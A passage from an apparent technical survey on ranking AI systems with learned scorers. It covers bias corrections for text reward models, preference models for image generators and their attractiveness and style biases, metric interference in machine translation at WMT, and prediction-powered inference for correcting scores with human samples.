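| FsfairX | Length correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

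Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as a correction without trade-offs, and it has almost none, but it also has very little effect. When they used the reward models to label new preference pairs, CIRM reduced the share of pairs in which the preferred answer had more exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9% for GRM, and raised it slightly for FsfairX. The share in which the preferred answer had more bold text stayed at about 65% for GRM and rose from 67.1% to 68.3% for FsfairX. The length correction, which doesn't take bold text into account, reduced that share for FsfairX to 61.3%.

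They count the length correction's losses on easy comparisons as a drawback. But GRM's losses would be expected once style no longer helps it pick the better answer, and its three accuracies end up nearly equal. FsfairX is overcorrected and starts to favour the plainer answer.

BiasReducer, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, changes only w, the weights of the final layer that produces the score. It first learns a direction C in the reward model's internal state that varies with a trait, then removes some of the weight along that direction:

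w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

When λ = 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. Formatting is one of seven traits BiasReducer can correct, alongside length, verbosity, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and flattery. For each new set of answers, it selects which traits to correct using the answers and their scores, but not people's preferences.

Combining several corrections raised the average accuracy of five reward models on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8%. Liu, Miao and colleagues also assembled 1,000 Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter of two answers, and the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The corrections raised the reward models' agreement with these votes from 32.8% to 50.8%. Because the method can correct several traits at once, these gains don't show how much of the formatting bias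 it removed.

It is also uncertain how much accuracy the corrections lose. Liu, Miao and colleagues limit how much accuracy each correction may lose on ordinary preference pairs, but their main results cover only tests designed to expose bias. People preferred the shorter answer in all 1,000 of their Arena votes, so a rule that always picked the shorter answer would agree with every vote. To find out whether BiasReducer makes a ranking of systems more accurate, an evaluator would also need votes in which people preferred the longer, more formatted answer.

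## Image generators ranked by learned preference scores

Researchers also use reward models to rank systems that make pictures from a written prompt. Three widely used reward models for this, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2, appeared in 2023. Their developers offered them as an alternative to FID, then the main metric for image generators. FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt or whether people like it.

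### Learning from choices between pictures

The training follows the recipe for text, except that people compare pictures made from the same prompt.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the first of the three. Trained annotators ranked four to nine pictures per prompt, considering how well each picture matched the prompt, how free it was of defects and whether it was harmless. Their rankings for 8,878 prompts gave about 137,000 comparisons.

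Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, instead built a public web app. A user wrote a prompt, saw two pictures and chose one or declared a tie, and the app replaced the rejected picture with a new one. They trained PickScore on about 584,000 of these choices. It turns the prompt and the picture into vectors and multiplies their inner product by a learned constant to get a score. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two pictures' scores into a predicted preference, as it does for text.

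*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPS v2, which works in much the same way. Its dataset contains 798,000 choices by 57 contractors. Both PickScore and HPS v2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. ImageReward started from a similar network called BLIP.

### Agreement with people, compared with FID

FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers. The evaluator then calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these numbers for the real pictures (r) and the generated ones (g), and combines them:

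FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. The formula doesn't include the prompts, so shuffling the pictures among the prompts would leave a generator's FID unchanged.

To compare ImageReward with FID, Xu and colleagues ranked six generators themselves. For each of 100 user prompts, they picked the best of ten pictures from each generator and ranked the six chosen pictures. ImageReward's mean scores put the generators in the same order, a Spearman correlation of 1.00. FID's correlation was 0.09, but it was calculated on pictures made from the captions of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The fair comparison is with ImageReward's correlation on those same captions, which was 0.77 because DALL-E 2 and Openjourney swapped places.

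ImageReward's perfect correlation over six systems is weak evidence that it ranks systems reliably. A random order would have only a 1 in 720 chance of matching, so the score clearly measures something people care about. But to rank all six correctly, it only has to get the five neighbouring pairs right, and with an independent 80% chance on each pair it would do so about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). CogView 2 was also easy to place last, since it won only 74 comparisons and the next-worst generator won 340.

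Kirstain and colleagues report an even starker contrast with FID across nine systems. PickScore's correlation with human rankings was 0.917 and FID's was −0.900, so people tended to rank systems lower when they had better FID scores. The nine systems were three generators, each at three values of the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that high guidance makes pictures more vivid, which people usually like, but also less like ordinary photographs, which worsens FID. If so, the result mostly reflects the guidance setting and is weaker evidence about how well FID compares different generators.

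The larger test of PickScore had the same limitation. It used 14,000 choices by users of the app to compare 45 systems, made from four generators at various guidance scales. PickScore's ratings of the systems had a correlation of 0.79 with the users' ratings. The correlation for ImageReward was 0.49, despite its perfect result in the earlier test.

### From a validated score to a scoreboard

Wu and colleagues used HPS v2 to score 20 image generators on a fixed list of 3,200 prompts, 800 each for animation, concept art, paintings and photographs, and published each generator's mean score for each style. Of the user prompts in the database they drew on, 28.5% contained the word "artstation", the name of a website for artists, and about 15% named the painter Greg Rutkowski. Such words help only generators trained on them, so Wu and colleagues first used ChatGPT to remove them.

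The main evidence for HPS v2 was that it agreed with people's choices between two pictures 83.3% of the time, more often than two people agreed with each other (78.1%). However, the test pictures came from nine generators and a set of real photographs, and none of the eight generators with the highest animation scores was among those nine. Most of the eight were community-made models such as Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Wu and colleagues note that community models consistently score higher than academic ones, but HPS v2's accuracy on other generators' pictures is weak evidence that people would also prefer the community models.

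Some gaps between models' scores are also tiny. For animation, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 scored 28.24 and Realistic Vision scored 28.22, while each model's score varied by about 0.14 between groups of 80 prompts.

### HPSv3 and newer generators

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argued that older reward models were trained on too narrow a range of pictures, mainly from Stable Diffusion and related models. They collected 1.17 million comparisons that included newer generators and high-quality photographs, then trained a reward model based on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. They also ranked 11 generators, including Flux-dev and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 12,000 prompts and compared the results with human judgments.

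The table shows each score's correlation with the human ranking in the three tests. It includes plain CLIP, which nobody had trained on preferences.

| Score | Xu and colleagues, 6 generators | Kirstain and colleagues, 45 settings | Ma and colleagues, 11 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| ImageReward | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| PickScore | – | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| HPS v2 | – | – | 0.87 |
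| HPSv3 | – | – | 0.94 |

In every column, the reward model whose developers ran the test scored best. The results could still be right, but they are flattering to the developers' own models. HPSv3's training data and test prompts came from the same dataset, and some of its training images came from the generators being tested. PickScore, however, did as well in a test run by others as in its own developers' test.

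The errors fell mainly among generators of similar quality. HPS v2 gave Playground v2.5, Infinity and Flux-dev identical scores, and Ma and colleagues found that PickScore worked well for weak generators but poorly for middling ones. HPSv3 separates the same three generators only slightly, scoring them 10.27, 10.26 and 10.43 on a scale where the listed scores range from −0.24 to 10.55.

PickScore's accuracy on image pairs fell from 79.8% on the HPS v2 test set to 65.6% on the newer one, while HPSv3's fell by only 8.5 percentage points. Unfamiliar pictures are one likely cause of the drop. The newer pairs were probably not harder for people to judge, since annotators agreed with one another more often on them.

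A human ranking from outside these projects would be a fairer standard. Arena has an image leaderboard based on human votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million Arena votes, covering more than 100 generators. During training, the researchers randomly changed the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation so that the reward model would depend less on them. This model's agreement with Arena's leaderboard would not be independent evidence, because it was trained on Arena's votes.

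### Plain pictures that the prompt asked for

Sometimes a user wants a blurry, badly lit or gloomy picture. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether reward models allow for this. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of ordinary photographs so that each asked for two to four conventionally bad qualities, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Ten generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. The reward models scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt.

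A large vision-language model labeled which picture better fit the rewritten prompt, and its labels agreed strongly with human ratings. The table gives the share of pairs in which each scorer chose the same picture.

| Scorer | Chooses the picture that fits the prompt |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
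| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

CLIP and BLIP processed the prompts correctly, so the reward models built on them must have lost some of that ability, or learned to give it less weight, during preference training. HPSv3, which agreed best with human rankings in its developers' test, did worse than chance. It also did worse than chance with emotions, choosing the angry version of a picture over the happy one only 19% of the time when the prompt described an angry face.

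These may not all be errors in predicting votes, because the standard here was which picture fit the prompt, and a voter might prefer the prettier one. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes chose a more attractive picture over one that fit the prompt better, although it had learned from people judging pictures for their own prompts. But a ranking that rewards ignoring the prompt would poorly serve someone who needs a generator that follows instructions.

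HPSv3 also penalises real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure, and used a generator to make a clean picture of the same subject for each. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the photograph's style. The gap was 13.2 points for imitations of worn or grainy film.

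They also report that about 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would place them tenth of 12 on the HPSv3 scoreboard. This is weaker evidence because the paintings had their own captions, and mean scores on different prompts are not comparable.

The evidence that preference models give higher scores to saturated colours is weaker. Ma and colleagues repeatedly selected the highest-scoring picture and used it as the starting point for the next round. The pictures became oversaturated when PickScore did the scoring, but Ma and colleagues give only examples of this, not measurements.

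### Attractive faces

In portraits, some of the bias comes from the people who supply the preferences. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, showed 47 participants sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Of the two real faces, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

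This could change how systems rank on a leaderboard. The researchers used the participants' rankings to simulate a contest between attractive AI-generated faces and less attractive real ones, and the AI-generated faces led by 124 Elo points. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 photographs along 40 traits, one at a time. The strength of the attractiveness edit correlated with scores from HPS v2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and ImageReward (0.30). For the first three, no other trait had a stronger correlation. ImageReward's smaller bias may come from its annotators' instructions, which included nothing about personal taste.

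In another experiment, HPS v2.1 gave higher scores to images that contradicted the prompt. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face", and an algorithm adjusted the random noise from which the image generator PixArt-α starts to raise the HPS v2.1 score. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, while attractiveness, rated from 0 to 1 by a separate network, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

Mannering and colleagues also propose a score correction similar to the one for length:

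corrected score = score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁.

For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. But it would not fix a ranking by mean score, because it leaves each generator's mean unchanged. The researchers fit the constants β₀ and β₁ separately for each generator while keeping the corrected scores as close as possible to the originals, which makes the best β₁ equal to −β₀ times the generator's average attractiveness. To lower the ranking of a generator that makes every face attractive, an evaluator would have to apply the same two constants to all generators.

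### Which biases have a counterpart in text

People often like vivid colour in pictures, just as they often like bold text and lists in written answers. A developer can add either without making the system more capable, by raising an image generator's guidance scale or changing a language model's system prompt. The penalty for plain pictures resembles the results on RM-Bench, where a polished wrong answer often beat a plain correct one. Most pictures can't be judged correct or incorrect, so the comparison has to use fit to the prompt instead.

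The length of a text answer has no close equivalent in images. A longer answer can contain more information, but an evaluator can ask every image generator for a picture of the same size. Resolution might matter in a similar way, and Wu and colleagues say they did not study its effect on human preference.

Biases about a person's appearance have no direct counterpart in chatbot tests, because chatbots' answers seldom depict anyone. These biases extend beyond attractiveness. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that when pictures differ mainly in the subject's race or gender, HPS and ImageReward generally rank those of White people highest. A generator that showed a more varied population could rank lower as a result.

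### Generators tuned on the scores that rank them

Developers also train generators to raise these scores, which can inflate them as ArmoRM's labels did for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures. Training makes pictures that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, while a penalty keeps the generator close to the original model.

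They checked for reward hacking with four other automatic metrics, including ImageReward, and report no loss of image quality. But without the penalty, the pictures for a given prompt became very similar. A reward-model ranking would not reflect this, because the model scores each picture separately. FID can detect it, because a less varied set of pictures has a different covariance.

*GRPO-Guard* (2025), which proposes a way to limit over-optimisation, also found relatively little reward hacking with PickScore. But agreement among automatic scores is limited evidence against reward hacking, because they may all be biased towards polished pictures.

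Human judgments show that some of the gain in preference scores is real. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to select the best of 100 pictures, people preferred it to an ordinary picture from the same generator 71.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues tuned a generator on ImageReward and report that people preferred its pictures to those from generators tuned by other methods.

The tests by Guo and colleagues show how tuning on one score can change a ranking by another. They included the version of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore and DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP. The table gives mean HPSv3 scores for pictures from the 300 ordinary captions and for those from the rewritten prompts that asked for bad qualities. All the scores are measured against the ordinary captions, so a generator that did as asked should score much lower in the last column. (The ordinary-caption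 scores follow from the published averages and differences.)

| Generator | Tuned on | Ordinary caption | Asked for bad qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | – | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, with Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Flux Dev | – | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 13.9 | 12.8 |

Stable Diffusion ranked below Flux Dev by HPSv3 score on ordinary captions, but ranked above it after being tuned on PickScore, even though HPSv3 was not used in the tuning. The scores alone cannot show how much of this rise people would agree with.

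The last column shows a weakness that testing only ordinary prompts would not reveal. DanceFlux scored higher when asked for a bad picture than Flux Dev did when asked for a normal one. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture for the rewritten prompt fit that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. The version of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore lost less of its ability to follow prompts. Its picture for the rewritten prompt was the better fit about as often as before tuning, but the requested flaws were milder.

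## Machine translation systems ranked by learned quality metrics

Machine translation has the longest record of ranking systems by learned scores and checking the rankings against human judgments. The two best-known families of scorers, which researchers call "metrics", are COMET and MetricX. Both use neural networks trained to predict the ratings people give to translations. The widely used COMET-22 is built on an older multilingual network, XLM-RoBERTa. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of MetricX, fine-tuned from Google's open Gemma 3 model on public WMT data.

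These metrics are close relatives of reward models, with two main differences. The first is that they learn from ratings of single translations instead of choices between two. A simple loss for such training is the squared error

L = (s(x, y, ref) − h)²,

where s is the metric's score for translation y of source sentence x, ref is a reference translation, and h is the human rating. Because the ratings fix the level of the scores, a metric doesn't have a reward model's arbitrary offsets between prompts. (Some researchers now train translation metrics on graded comparisons between two translations, which brings them closer to reward models.)

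The second difference is that translation metrics can compare a system's output with a reference, a translation treated as a good answer, while reward models for chatbots usually have nothing to compare an answer with. Some metrics, such as COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET, use only the source sentence and the system's translation. Translation researchers call this quality estimation.

Developers also use these metrics as rewards when they select training data, train systems, or choose the final translation from several candidates. Each of these uses can distort a later ranking by the same metric.

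### The yearly contest at WMT

The evidence comes from WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation. Developers submit translations of the same texts, and the organisers rank the systems by both automatic metrics and human ratings. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 contest, which used professional annotators and followed 18 earlier editions of the conference. The tests on chatbots and image generators in the previous sections all date from 2022 or later.

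Developers also use metrics to decide whether to release a new version of a system. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), an extensive evaluation of translation metrics, takes its title from this decision. The new version is usually close in quality to the old one, which makes the two hard to rank with any metric.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that a few unusually good or bad systems can create false confidence in a metric. The danger is greatest with Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and not just the order. Here is an invented example:

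| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 80 |
| B | 72 | 81 |
| C | 71 | 82 |
| D | 70 | 83 |
| E | 40 | 50 |

The metric ranks the four good systems in reverse order, yet Pearson's correlation is 0.99 because system E is so far below the rest. Kendall's tau is −0.2. Without system E, both coefficients would be −1.

Human ratings of a single translation are also noisy. For *Hy-MT3*, a report on Tencent's translation models, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten annotators rate 651 translations from 0 to 100. The ten ratings of the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. If the errors are independent, averaging over 500 translations reduces this noise to about 0.7 points. Averaging over more translations does not help, however, if one system happens to get the stricter annotators.

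Metrics have also influenced which systems people rated. In its plans for the latest contest, WMT (2026) said that it would no longer use automatic scores to drop weak systems before the human evaluation, although it might still remove obvious outliers. Under the old practice, if a metric underrated a good system so badly that the organisers dropped it, no human rating could expose the error.

### Letting a metric choose the translation

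A translation system can produce many translations of a sentence. Greedy decoding, the usual shortcut, produces one by taking the most probable next word at each step. Developers can often get a better translation by generating several candidates and using a metric to choose among them.

Reranking is the simpler method. The system samples, say, 20 candidates, scores each one with a metric that needs no reference translation, and outputs the one with the highest score.

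Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, makes it possible to use a metric that does need a reference. No reference exists when a user asks for a translation, so each candidate is compared with the other candidates as if they were references. With N candidates, the system outputs the candidate yᵢ with the highest average

(1 / (N − 1)) × Σ M(x, yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all j other than i,

where M is the metric. The method chooses the translation that should do best if any of the others might be the right one. Here is an example with three candidates:

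| Candidate | Score with A as reference | With B as reference | With C as reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.88 | – | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.78 | – | 0.72 |

The system outputs B. With 20 candidates it needs 380 such scores for each sentence, compared with 20 for reranking.

People generally prefer the translations that these methods select, so using them is legitimate. But choosing translations by their scores also favors those that the metric overrates, as with the answers that ArmoRM chose for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO. The later evaluation uses a real reference instead of the other candidates, but it relies on the same network, which has the same weaknesses.

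In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the WMT organisers (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) published an early ranking based on metrics. They warned that it might favour systems using reranking or minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

### Tower-v2 at WMT 2024

The clearest example is Tower-v2-MBR, a 70-billion-parameter system that entered WMT 2024 and used COMET to choose its translations. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) report that automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human evaluators did not. Several of these researchers had helped develop both COMET and the Tower models, so they were criticising the score of their own group's system.

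The organisers produced that ranking with AutoRank, which combined MetricX-XL and COMETKiwi-XL, rather than with the original COMET. For each language pair, AutoRank rescaled each metric's system averages to run from 1 to the number of systems, then averaged the two results. Tower-v2-MBR's first places therefore suggest that evaluating with a different metric may not be enough, especially when one of the evaluation metrics is related to the one that chose the translations.

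Pombal and colleagues call the problem metric interference. It is direct when a metric is used to choose the outputs, as in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, and indirect when the metric is used earlier, to select the system's training data or in preference training. They tested one case of each.

### Training data chosen by three metrics

For the indirect case, the researchers trained four copies of Gemma-2B, a small language model, each on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One copy got a random sample. The other three got the examples that COMETKiwi, MetricX or xCOMET (another member of the COMET family) scored highest without a reference translation. The table shows how the four copies did on English-to-Chinese translation. Its three learned metrics use a reference, so none is exactly the one that chose the data. chrF is an older metric that only counts overlapping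 strings of characters.

| Training data chosen by | COMET | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 76.78 | 70.19 | 3.78 | 24.36 |
| COMETKiwi | 79.28 | 74.35 | 2.86 | 26.57 |
| xCOMET | 77.51 | 75.27 | 2.97 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 78.74 | 74.85 | 2.66 | 24.04 |

All three learned metrics score models trained on selected data above those trained on random data. But each gives its highest score to the model trained on data selected by a related metric, so choosing a metric would in effect decide the winner. Pombal and colleagues conclude that this interference makes it hard to tell which filter is best. The model trained on COMETKiwi's data scores best on chrF, which is some outside support for that filter, though chrF is a crude standard.

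### Does the distortion reach related metrics?

To test direct interference, Pombal and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2. They generated 20 candidates per sentence and chose among them by MBR with different metrics. The table again shows results for English to Chinese, and includes BLEURT, another learned metric that uses a reference.

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
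|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Again, each metric gives its highest score to the translations it was used to select. COMET scores the translations selected with it 1.16 points higher than those from greedy decoding. According to earlier research, people should agree more than 90% of the time with a lead larger than one COMET point, but Pombal and colleagues, who cite this research, suspect that interference makes that figure too high.

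The average scores don't show whether the distortion spreads to other metrics. xCOMET and MetricX both give higher scores to the translations selected using COMET, but those translations may actually be better. BLEURT scores them slightly below the output of greedy decoding. In the other three language directions tested, COMET and BLEURT each score the translations selected using the other metric as an improvement.

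Pombal and colleagues compared changes in COMET and chrF scores for individual sentences. As a baseline, they compared the 70-billion-parameter Tower-v2 with the 7-billion-parameter version, both using greedy decoding. The two scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they switched the smaller model from greedy decoding to COMET-based MBR decoding, the scores moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, but for roughly 33% COMET rose and chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

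When BLEURT chose the translations, COMET's scores shifted similarly relative to chrF, but by less. Pombal and colleagues conclude that a metric related to the one used for selection is also biased, though less so. They attribute this bias to the similar data and network designs of most learned metrics.

However, a comparison with chrF cannot prove that, because chrF gives lower scores to good translations that use different words from the reference. Part of the gap between the two metrics could be an error in chrF, as Pombal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

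Human ratings of English-to-Chinese translations at WMT 2024 provide better evidence, at least for the metric used in selection. Tower-v2-MBR and GPT-4 were each compared with the same four systems, none of which had used COMET. Relative to the differences in human ratings, COMET scores were more favourable to Tower-v2-MBR than to GPT-4. This supports the claim that COMET overrated Tower-v2-MBR, but it doesn't isolate MBR as the cause, because Tower and GPT-4 differ in many other ways and the Tower developers had also used quality metrics to filter training data.

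The same problem occurred when LLM judges chose the translations. In Chinese-to-English translation, MBR with Prometheus 2, a language model trained to grade text, raised the average Prometheus 2 grade from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

### Correcting the score with other metrics

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It predicts a translation's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics, after training on translations that COMET did not influence. Suppose translations with a certain combination of chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores normally get a COMET score of 84. If a translation chosen using COMET has the same combination but a COMET score of 87, MintAdjust replaces the 87 with 84.

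The method needs no human ratings, but the evaluator must know which metric the system used and have translations from at least one system that did not use it. The other metrics may also be biased towards that system's translations, so the prediction can still be too high. Pombal and colleagues hope that using several metrics will dilute each one's bias.

They tested MintAdjust on every pair of WMT 2024 systems that included Tower-v2-MBR, using a measure called soft pairwise accuracy. For systems i and j, let pʰ be the human ranking's confidence that i is better, based on a significance test, and pᵐ the metric's confidence. The pair then scores

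1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|,

and soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs. If the human ratings give a confidence of 95% and the metric gives 70%, the pair scores 0.75. The table also has a column for pairs in which the other system was GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Evaluator | All pairs with Tower-v2-MBR | Pairs with the three strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
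| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| COMET corrected by MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction improves COMET's overall result by a negligible 0.0001 and its result against strong systems by only 0.0071. One of the three strong systems was missing for Icelandic, leaving 32 such pairs, so the second gain amounts to about a quarter of one pair. These margins are too small to recommend MintAdjust, although it has the highest averages and Pombal and colleagues say it ranks systems more accurately than existing metrics.

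COMET did at least as well as xCOMET and MetricX, even though Tower-v2-MBR had used COMET to choose translations.

The identical results for xCOMET and AutoRank suggest that both put Tower-v2-MBR ahead of every rival with almost complete confidence. If so, the score for each pair would equal the confidence in a Tower win implied by the human ratings, and a rule that always declared Tower the winner would also score 0.8199. The human ratings would then also have favoured Tower on average, even against the three strong systems, but much less decisively. The metrics' main fault would be overconfidence in a system that really was good.

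MintAdjust's accuracy over all pairs rose to 0.8656 when Pombal and colleagues trained it on translations from all the other systems and used only metrics that need a reference. This was the best result on the test data among the 18 combinations of training systems and metrics they tried, so another year's contest would be a fairer test of these settings. The choice of metrics also accounts for part of the gain. With the same metrics, the accuracy of a plain average of rescaled sentence scores, with no learned correction, rose from 0.8190 to 0.8457.

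### Empty and wrong-language translations

Some of COMET's errors are unrelated to selection. According to *MT quality evaluation in the age of LLM-based MT*, by the translation company Translated, an empty translation can get a COMET score of about 0.32. Translations into the wrong language sometimes score higher than empty or random text in the right one.

An empty translation usually counts against a system in the ranking, but less than it should. If a system that normally scores 0.85 returns nothing for 2% of sentences, its average falls by about 1.1 points on the 100-point scale. It would fall by 1.7 if empty translations scored zero. Wrong-language output is more worrying because a fluent sentence in the wrong language may lower the average even less and is just as useless to the reader. An evaluator can detect both faults automatically and score them zero, as Zheng and colleagues do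 for empty translations in their own evaluations.

Scores also depend on which COMET model produced them. In the test by Pombal and colleagues, the same greedy translations scored 87.22 with COMET-22, 81.23 with COMETKiwi and 87.27 with xCOMET. If a paper reports only a "COMET score", readers can't tell whether that score is comparable with another paper's.

Comparisons between languages can also be biased. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), a listing of the conference programme, includes a paper on correcting COMET's bias between the scripts of Indian languages. The paper's title attributes the bias to the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces for the network. Such a bias should distort rankings less within one language pair, where all the systems normally write in the same script, than in an average over several languages.

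### COMET against newer judges in 2026

LLM judges have become strong competitors to COMET. At WMT 2025, they did well at ranking systems, while older metrics that use reference translations were better at scoring individual segments. By 2026, the best LLM judges led at both tasks. Zheng and colleagues reproduce some of the official results for eight translation directions, but none for MetricX. The last column shows how well the difference between an evaluator's scores for two translations tracked the difference in their human ratings.

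| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Soft pairwise accuracy on systems | Correlation on segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (LLM judge) | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (LLM judge) | No | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The conventional metric chrF beat the Llama judge on both measures, an exception to Zheng and colleagues' claim that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly beat the conventional metrics.

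Surprisingly, chrF ranked systems better than COMET-22, even though it does not model meaning. Metric interference is one possible explanation. If many developers select translations or training data with metrics related to COMET, those metrics will overrate their systems, and few developers have a reason to optimise for chrF. But the 2024 pairs with Tower-v2-MBR also had interference, and chrF did far worse than COMET on them.

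The references may also have helped chrF. The WMT (2026) task description says that any references would be machine translations that people had edited, or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed. A system similar to the one that produced a reference will share more of the reference's wording. If the references came from the best systems, chrF would rank those systems highly, and so would people. COMET-22 was also trained several years ago on ratings of earlier translations, which probably contained different mistakes. The published scores don't separate these explanations. Comparing COMET's errors on systems that selected translations by metric with its errors on other systems would show how much interference matters.

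LLM judges may also favour particular systems. Zheng and colleagues rank translation systems with TransRubric, an evaluator that averages the scores of two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in reasoning mode ranks first as a translator, averaging 94.1 against the runner-up's 92.1. A second evaluator, which uses an OpenAI model as the judge, ranks it fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Only 0.6 points separate these four on the second evaluator, so their order is uncertain, but DeepSeek has a clear lead only when it is one of the judges.

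## Correcting a reward-model ranking with a small human sample

Most of the corrections so far start from a suspected cause of error, such as length. CHARM's offset works for any cause, but it relies on an Arena rating that isn't based on the particular answers being scored. An evaluator can instead ask people to judge a random sample of the answers that the reward model scored. The evaluator can then use their votes to estimate the reward model's error, whatever its cause, and subtract it from the result on all the other prompts.

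### The estimator

The method is called prediction-powered inference. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for any study that combines a few real measurements with many machine predictions. In *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to evaluating AI systems.

Take two systems, A and B. For each prompt, let s be 1 if a person prefers A's answer and 0 if they prefer B's, and let s̃ be the same for the reward model. The evaluator has both verdicts on n prompts and only the reward model's on another N. The plain estimate of A's human win rate is

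(average of s̃ over the N prompts) + (average of s − s̃ over the n prompts).

The second term estimates the reward model's error. If both sets of prompts are random samples from the same source, the corrected estimate has expected value E[s̃] + E[s] − E[s̃] = E[s], so it is right on average no matter how biased the reward model is.

Being right on average doesn't make an estimate precise. The variance of the plain estimate is

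Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n.

A large N makes the first part negligible, but the second part depends on how often the reward model and the voters disagree. If they disagree a lot, the correction adds more noise than the extra prompts remove. The weighted form therefore multiplies the reward model's verdicts by a number λ:

λ × (average of s̃ over the N prompts) + (average of s − λs̃ over the n prompts).

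With λ = 1 this is the plain estimate, and with λ = 0 it uses the votes alone. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(s, s̃) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(s̃)).

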